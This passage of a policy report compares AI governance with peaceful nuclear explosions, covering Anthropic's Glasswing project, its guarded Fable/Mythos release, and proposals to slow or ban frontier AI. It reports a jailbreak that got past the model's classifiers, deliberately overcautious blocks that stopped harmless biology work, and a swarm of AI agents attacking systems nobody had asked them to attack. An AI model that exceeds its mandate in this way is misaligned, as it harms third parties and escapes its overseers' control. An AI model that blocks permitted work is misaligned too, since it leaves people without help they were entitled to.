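| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that maintainers had heard about | 530 |
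| Flaws among those 530 that maintainers had fixed | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, a good result for an automated search. But maintainers had fixed only 14 percent of the serious flaws they had been told about. The figure is low partly because they normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. There are also too few maintainers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design the repairs.

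Companies that could repair their own code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Extra spending may explain part of the increase, but the repairs were still a real benefit, and they came within weeks.

Anthropic expects such models to make software much safer eventually, but acknowledges that the interim is risky because people now find flaws much faster than they fix them. In June it extended access to about 150 more organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

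### One model under two names

In the May follow-up, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released one to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position.

The new model came in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that Anthropic partly lifts for Mythos. AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable for signs of misuse. If a request seems to concern hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic reported at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It had made the classifiers overcautious so that it could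 release the model sooner.

Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. AISI had made some progress toward one in a short test. Later in June, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* on 1 July that a jailbreak technique had prompted the US government to impose export controls. Both versions were available again by then, and a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

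The suspension can support either side. Anthropic's own tests had failed to prevent the problem, but the government noticed it and the company corrected it in about three weeks. A developer can also change a model's safeguards after release, as long as the model runs only on computers that the developer or its partners control.

Anthropic has kept the arrangement since. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organizations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

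Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that without safeguards, people could misuse the model to carry out large cyberattacks or build biological weapons. It also shows how quickly restricted skills reach cheaper models. On a test of multistep cyberattacks, Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 67.6 percent without its safeguards, higher than the 61.7 percent scored by Mythos 5.1, which was released in September. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent. Anthropic therefore has to put safeguards on its everyday models as well as its best one.

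### Biological design

Biology poses a similar problem, but the benefits take longer to confirm and a mistake could be harder to correct. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, it blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, partly because the models had become better at practical scientific work.

It gave an example from gene therapy, in which doctors use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. Mythos-class models were better than AI systems built specifically for protein research at predicting how certain genetic changes would affect such a virus, even though Anthropic had not trained the Mythos-class models for the task. The result was promising for medicine, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

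The broad block also stopped harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic reduced the number of biology blocks by about 85 percent, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. If the new safeguards are as effective as the old ones, most of the original blocks were unnecessary. But vaccine research depends on virology, so some valuable work presumably still requires special permission.

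Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, a research organization in California, thinks no safeguard can fully separate good uses from bad ones. He argues in *Which Future?* (2026) that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". For example, scientists who learn how to reduce a treatment's side effects usually also learn something about how to increase them.

Nielsen is especially doubtful about safeguards on openly published models, because anyone with a copy can retrain it. Medical companies may have good commercial reasons to do so. This objection applies less to Fable, because Anthropic does not give out copies. But Nielsen also expects many organizations to build similar models with weak safeguards or none, whatever the most careful company does.

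Nielsen would put more effort into protecting the world outside the model, as societies do with fire. The United States spent more than $300 billion in 2014 on measures such as safer materials, building codes and fire detection, while nobody tries to make matches that cannot start a harmful fire. Defenses against dangerous biology could work similarly, but they take years to build, and he admits that nobody has a convincing overall plan.

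### Benefits to science and medicine

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He says he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

It is too early to check that forecast. Anthropic reports that its protein designers completed parts of the drug design process about ten times faster with Mythos 5. The model produced strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. Researchers still have to show that a candidate is safe and effective in people before it can become a medicine. The results in mathematics and physics are more complete. In testing before its release, the 5.2 model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer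 can check.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, which is a large benefit if they spend the time well. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25 percent who said it had shrunk. AI had made it easier to think of ideas, while testing them still took time. The maintainers in Project Glasswing had the same difficulty with repairs.

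The best evidence of a medical benefit comes from a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026). Screening by radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual reading by two radiologists, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

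The trial is strong evidence for AI in medicine but weak evidence for frontier models, because it tested a specialized system for reading mammograms. A health service could use the system to find cancers even if no company ever built a model that could break into a computer. People who defend frontier models by pointing to medicine therefore have to say which benefits a specialized system could not provide.

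### The case for guarding access

Project Glasswing is the best argument for developing dangerous capabilities and controlling who can use them. The software flaws already existed, some for decades, and anyone who found them could have exploited them. Other companies were not far behind Anthropic. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as an early version of Mythos Preview. If attackers were going to have such a model soon, it made sense to let the people responsible for important software use one first.

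This case is strong for a capability that is about to spread anyway, but weaker as a reason to create the next one, because a leading company also affects how soon others catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic makes up for this by starting what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. His claim is very hard to check because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

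Guarded access also relies on the developer to decide when its safeguards are good enough, at least until a government intervenes. Anthropic earns money from Fable, so it has a reason to decide early. Critics can want someone else to make that decision without assuming bad faith, just as Plowshare's critics wanted someone other than the AEC to decide.

### The case for slowing down

Amodei now wants governments to share the decision. He still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. But he argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

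Amodei gave two reasons in September. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

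His November essay proposes five principles for a law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
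- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit, such as a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build its successors, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anyone who believes in AI's benefits has a reason to prefer a slowdown to a ban, because a slowdown postpones the benefits instead of giving them up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But if AI is about to cure most major diseases, people who could have been saved will die during the delay, so supporters of a slowdown have to believe that it would prevent a greater loss.

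Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment (making sure a model behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, a much shorter wait than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for the law, as Parekh noted in *AI* (2026).

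Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may have hurt Anthropic considerably, but it did little to slow AI as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This supports Amodei's view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company that refuses to slow down can put the public at risk.

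The five principles mainly concern risk and speed. As Stanton describes them, none would require a company to show that the benefits it promised had appeared.

### The case for specialized tools and a ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Superintelligence generally means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw such systems and others with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

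A ban is much easier to accept if specialized tools can provide most of the benefits. The Swedish trial shows that at least one such tool can improve medical care without creating a general ability to hack. Regulators can also test a mammography system against a clear standard, because they know what it is for. A frontier model has so many uses that its developer cannot test them all, and people may discover a dangerous one after its release.

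Anthropic's gene therapy test is the best evidence against relying on specialized tools, because a general model outperformed AI systems built for protein work. It was a single test of a fairly simple property, and specialized systems may still be better at other tasks. But general models can operate specialized tools and build new ones. Mythos 5 used existing protein design software in its drug work. In another project, with only broad directions from people, it designed and trained a small model for comparing cells across species. That model outperformed one recently published in *Science*, although it was 100 times smaller. A ban on general models could therefore deprive researchers of some specialized ones too.

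Specialized tools are not always safe either. Software that designs viruses for gene therapy is specialized, but Nielsen's concern about dual-use knowledge applies directly to it. The argument for specialized tools is strongest when their purpose is narrow and harmless, such as reading scans. It is much weaker in biology, where a tool may be dangerous because it does its one job so well.

Software security is a difficult case for supporters of a ban. Defenders may not need superintelligence, and many older models can find flaws. But Mythos Preview's skill at hacking came from its general ability to write and reason about code, so a limit low enough to prevent that skill would probably also have prevented much of the help that programmers get from AI.

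### Critics of the limits

Some critics object to Amodei's plan because of who proposed it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, for example by making compliance too expensive for new competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine National Review, says that Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

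The suspicion is reasonable. A company that already employs hundreds of safety specialists can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small rival can, and a limit on how fast the industry advances might help the current leaders stay ahead. Anthropic had also gone public less than two weeks before the November essay. Its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay, according to Parekh, so investors did not seem to think the proposals would hurt the company.

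But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, which a company seeking only an advantage would be unlikely to request. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, whereas companies that want light regulation usually prefer one federal law that overrides the states. The rules could be good even if Anthropic would profit from them. Congress could reduce the advantage to large companies by applying the rules only to the most capable models, or by paying for the tests.

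Opponents of the Sanders and Casar bill raise a different objection, that it would ban useful AI along with the dangerous kind. The libertarian magazine Reason ran the headline *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The objection is serious because the bill covers precursor traits as well as superintelligence. If existing models have those traits, people would lose tools they already use for programming and research, and software maintainers would lose a way to find flaws that foreign attackers might still find with their own models. A narrower definition would avoid some of these losses, but would also let companies get closer to the systems the bill is meant to prevent.

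Congress may soon have to choose among these positions, because Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

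## How far the comparison with AI holds

People who argue about AI often cite nuclear history, but seldom peaceful nuclear explosions. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating technology, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Others think the two technologies differ so much that the comparison is misleading.

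### The research so far

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that search nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover early attempts to control a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules. Several study the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of nuclear materials, which the Soviet Union rejected. Others study the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the regulation of nuclear power. Hatz's chapter does not mention peaceful nuclear explosions.

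Hatz argues that nuclear history gives researchers concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These benefits do not require AI to be much like a bomb, and finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful in itself. This is a low standard, which the history of many other technologies could also meet.

Other researchers study technologies that people gave up or held back. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collects examples ranging from nuclear-powered aircraft to weather weapons. One is Edward Teller's idea for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Maas also counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that governments started or considered and mostly abandoned.

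Nobody appears to have published an in-depth study of peaceful nuclear explosions as a precedent for AI. AI Impacts, a research group, has written case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit global warming) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Its list of further candidates, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes "Use of nuclear explosions in construction", but only among cases the group had not investigated.

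Peaceful nuclear explosions may not belong on AI Impacts' list, which is meant for cases where concern about distant harm or ethics overcame a strong incentive. If Plowshare ended mainly because it was uneconomic, there was little incentive to overcome. The Soviet case comes closer, since the leaders gave up explosions that some ministries still wanted, but they did so to get a ban on weapons tests. Maas warns, however, that people looking back at an abandoned technology tend to assume it could never have worked, and so overlook the effect of treaties, infighting or public pressure.

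### Separating civilian from harmful use

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, make a strong case that nuclear technology was easier to control than AI. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from the used fuel, two steps they consider unique to bomb-making. The United States has energy agreements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep their nuclear programs civilian. AI has no such steps separating civilian use from weapons use, because the same system that helps scientists make new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

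Röhrlich replies that governments negotiated the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology, and that it was not inherent in the technology. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where that line was. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but the law article *What's Intent Got to Do With It* notes that the treaty never defines a "peaceful purpose". India's 1974 device also blurs the line, because its plutonium came from a civilian heavy-water reactor, a type that the agreements Klyman and Piliero describe now rule out.

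Peaceful nuclear explosives are harder to separate from weapons than reactors are. A country can build a power plant without coming close to building a bomb, but an explosive for a gas well is already a working nuclear device. Negotiators never found a technical difference between peaceful and military explosives. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose text appears in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), avoids the problem by prohibiting "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". In this respect, an AI model is more like a nuclear explosive than a reactor, because its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, are the same whether a chemist or a terrorist uses it.

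The treaty's solution would be much harder to apply to AI. In a framework discussed in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is part of military and economic life. Peaceful explosions were hard to distinguish from weapons tests, but hardly anyone depended on them, so governments could agree to ban them all. A large cluster of AI chips is easy to see, but the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

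Zero is also an obvious limit for nuclear explosions. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old, crude one changes its position in the world. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, so any limit short of a complete ban has to be set at some point along a continuous range. The 150-kiloton limit of the 1970s was a similar compromise, but it represented the same explosive yield from year to year.

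AI developers can screen each request and refuse the dangerous ones, as Anthropic does with Fable. Plowshare lacked this option because nobody could build a nuclear explosive that worked in a gas well but not in a weapon. Screening separates safe uses from dangerous ones only as long as the developer controls the weights, because retraining a copy to remove its safeguards is easy and cheap, as Klyman and Piliero note.

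### Measuring harm from outside

Fallout let outsiders check what governments told them. Monitors detected Chagan's cloud over Japan, and volunteers in St. Louis collected baby teeth, without needing permission from the Soviet government or the AEC. AI development leaves no comparable physical trace. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) observes that nuclear weapons programs produce objects and events that others can track, such as fissile material and test explosions, while AI development produces weights and code. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, even a data center training an AI model may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine.

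Measuring fallout was harder than this contrast suggests. Official monitors probably missed the most contaminated milk in 1962, and the Chariot biologists had to work out a food chain before anyone understood why caribou meat mattered. Measurements were useful only if someone already had some idea how the harm would reach people.

That idea is often missing with AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off catastrophically dangerous AI development on its own. Vermeer found in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigor of nuclear ones. Incidents since then, such as the attack by a swarm of AI agents, have made some of the risks more concrete.

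Testers can examine an AI model before its release, whereas fallout appears only after an explosion. Britain's AI Security Institute examined Mythos Preview's hacking skills in this way. But testers usually need the developer's cooperation, while a scientist could measure fallout in a milk sample without the AEC's. Barnett therefore wants governments to require developers to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips, and to protect employees who speak out. Another option in the paper is permanent inspectors inside the companies, modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's.

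Chips are the closest thing AI has to a physical trace. Barnett reports that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Hatz describes a 2023 study by Baker that found the problems of verifying an AI treaty might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on such hardware. But counting chips is more like weighing uranium than testing milk for fallout, because it measures how much AI a country could build rather than how that AI affects people.

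Measuring harm late could also matter more with AI. AI Impacts points out that the risks of most earlier technologies grew with the amount in use. For somebody worried about nuclear waste, for example, two nuclear plants are about twice as bad as one. Plowshare's small tests revealed dangers before anyone had fired hundreds of explosives to dig a canal. If a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, measuring the damage afterwards would not help.

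### Finding a substitute

Plowshare's critics could usually name another way to do the same job. Companies could crack rock with fluid or dissolve caverns in salt, and Arizona could build an ordinary dam. AI has so many uses that nobody can name a single substitute for it. AI Frontiers treats this generality as a basic reason to reject the nuclear comparison. Nuclear technology matters most in world politics as a weapon, and it supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, while AI can be useful in almost any industry.

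Each civilian use of AI can be compared with its substitutes, as the General Accounting Office did for gas. A hospital can look for breast cancer with a specialized system, though a gene therapy laboratory may do better with a general model. The comparison also depends on what a government would prohibit. Barnett describes a plan that would ban training runs above a computation limit but allow continued use of existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. Under that rule, the main substitute for the next model would be the current one, which can already write software and find flaws in it.

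Companies would then have to show what a stronger model adds. They could probably do so for some tasks, such as designing drugs, where newer models have improved on older ones. It is much harder to say how many diseases today's models could help cure if researchers had another ten years to use them.

A safer alternative can be judged too early, when it looks weak because nobody has invested in it. In gas stimulation, hydraulic fracturing was still unproven in the deep Rocky Mountain basins in 1973, after years in which the government had paid only for the nuclear method.

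The same argument can support a technology that a government stops. AI Impacts found that nuclear power plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. Plowshare's defenders could say that its engineers had even fewer chances to learn, with only three gas wells. A long pause in AI could similarly prevent developers from learning how to make advanced models safer, unless the rules allowed that research.

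### Who pays

Plowshare never sold the gas it produced, while AI already has paying customers and more than a billion users. ChatGPT alone gained 100 million users within months of its release, according to Klyman and Piliero.

AI's greater usefulness is a large difference from peaceful nuclear explosions, and even supporters of a halt accept it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues that governments should be able to shut down dangerous AI work worldwide, acknowledges that similar past cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, while AI is likely to be extremely useful, both economically and militarily, before progress must stop.

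Maas lists three features that seem to have helped countries give up a technology. Plowshare had all three, but Maas judges them absent or weaker for AI.

| Feature | Plowshare | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow development, with no profitable uses along the way | About twenty years without a commercial sale | Companies sell each new generation of models |
| One institution in control | The AEC supplied every explosive | Many companies compete in several countries |
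| Public aversion | An official called opinion "downright hostile" in 1976 | More than a billion people use it, although many of its risks worry the public |

The difference in the second row, who builds the technology, also makes AI hard for any one government to stop. In 2023, according to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two.

Large potential gains do not always overcome opposition. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion, yet climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even research on it. The group rightly doubts its own examples, because it is unclear who could have collected the money. A cooler climate would benefit people who never paid for it, while an AI company can charge its customers.

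The Soviet program is a better counterexample, since its customers wanted more explosions and its leaders stopped anyway. But those customers were government ministries, which could not sue or finance an election campaign. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation. Investors have also paid for huge data centers, expecting models to keep improving. Letting companies sell their existing models would reduce the losses from a halt but not eliminate them.

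However, sales show only that a product was worth its price to the customers, not that its benefits outweigh the risks to everyone else. Even if Rio Blanco had made a profit, people downwind could have objected to the radioactive gas burned at the well.

### Keeping a capability stopped

No government appears to have declared a peaceful nuclear explosion since 1988. Weapons laboratories still know how to make the explosives, but they need plutonium or enriched uranium, and seismometers around the world would probably detect an explosion. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold so effectively. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken many of them to China, and better algorithms can make up for a shortage. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI's risks to nuclear ones but notes that models, unlike nuclear material,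 spread easily once somebody releases their weights.

Barnett explains why a finished model is hard to take back. Training one may require 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI, but only a few are needed to run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines. A company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that every copy was gone.

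A limit on training would also become less effective as algorithms improved. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If progress continued at those rates for three years, with the same chips and the same training time, developers would need:

100,000 ÷ 3³ = about 3,700 chips

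100,000 ÷ 60³ = less than one chip

The range is too wide to predict how long a fixed limit would last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore restricts some research as well as training. The restricted research includes ways to make AI more capable without extra computation and new ways to make chips that inspectors could not track. Nuclear test bans did not need to restrict computer studies of explosions, because physicists would still need nuclear material to set one off.

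Governments would have a better chance if they acted before anyone trained the dangerous model, when there would be no weights to copy. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent an innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing technology from spreading. Barnett thinks prevention is still possible for AI, because a small number of factories make nearly all the most advanced chips and relatively few researchers can advance the frontier. Both advantages could disappear if chips spread more widely or AI systems took over the research. Barnett also warns that there may be no clear sign before it is too late.

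Plowshare stopped after its designers had built and tested their explosives, and it has not returned. Stopping AI at a similar stage would require controlling everyone who already had a copy of a model.

Vermeer gives one example of such controls succeeding and one of them failing. In the 1970s, biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments until they agreed on safety rules, and research centers everywhere observed the pause. In 2018, a Chinese scientist ignored regulations and public warnings and announced the first babies born from genetically edited embryos. He later received a three-year prison sentence, but his case showed that one laboratory could break a widely shared norm.

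Encryption software is closer to AI than nuclear explosives are, because people can copy it. The US government tried to restrict its export, but the controls failed to stop the spread of open-source programs, and constitutional protection of free speech put their legal basis in doubt. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any system that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.
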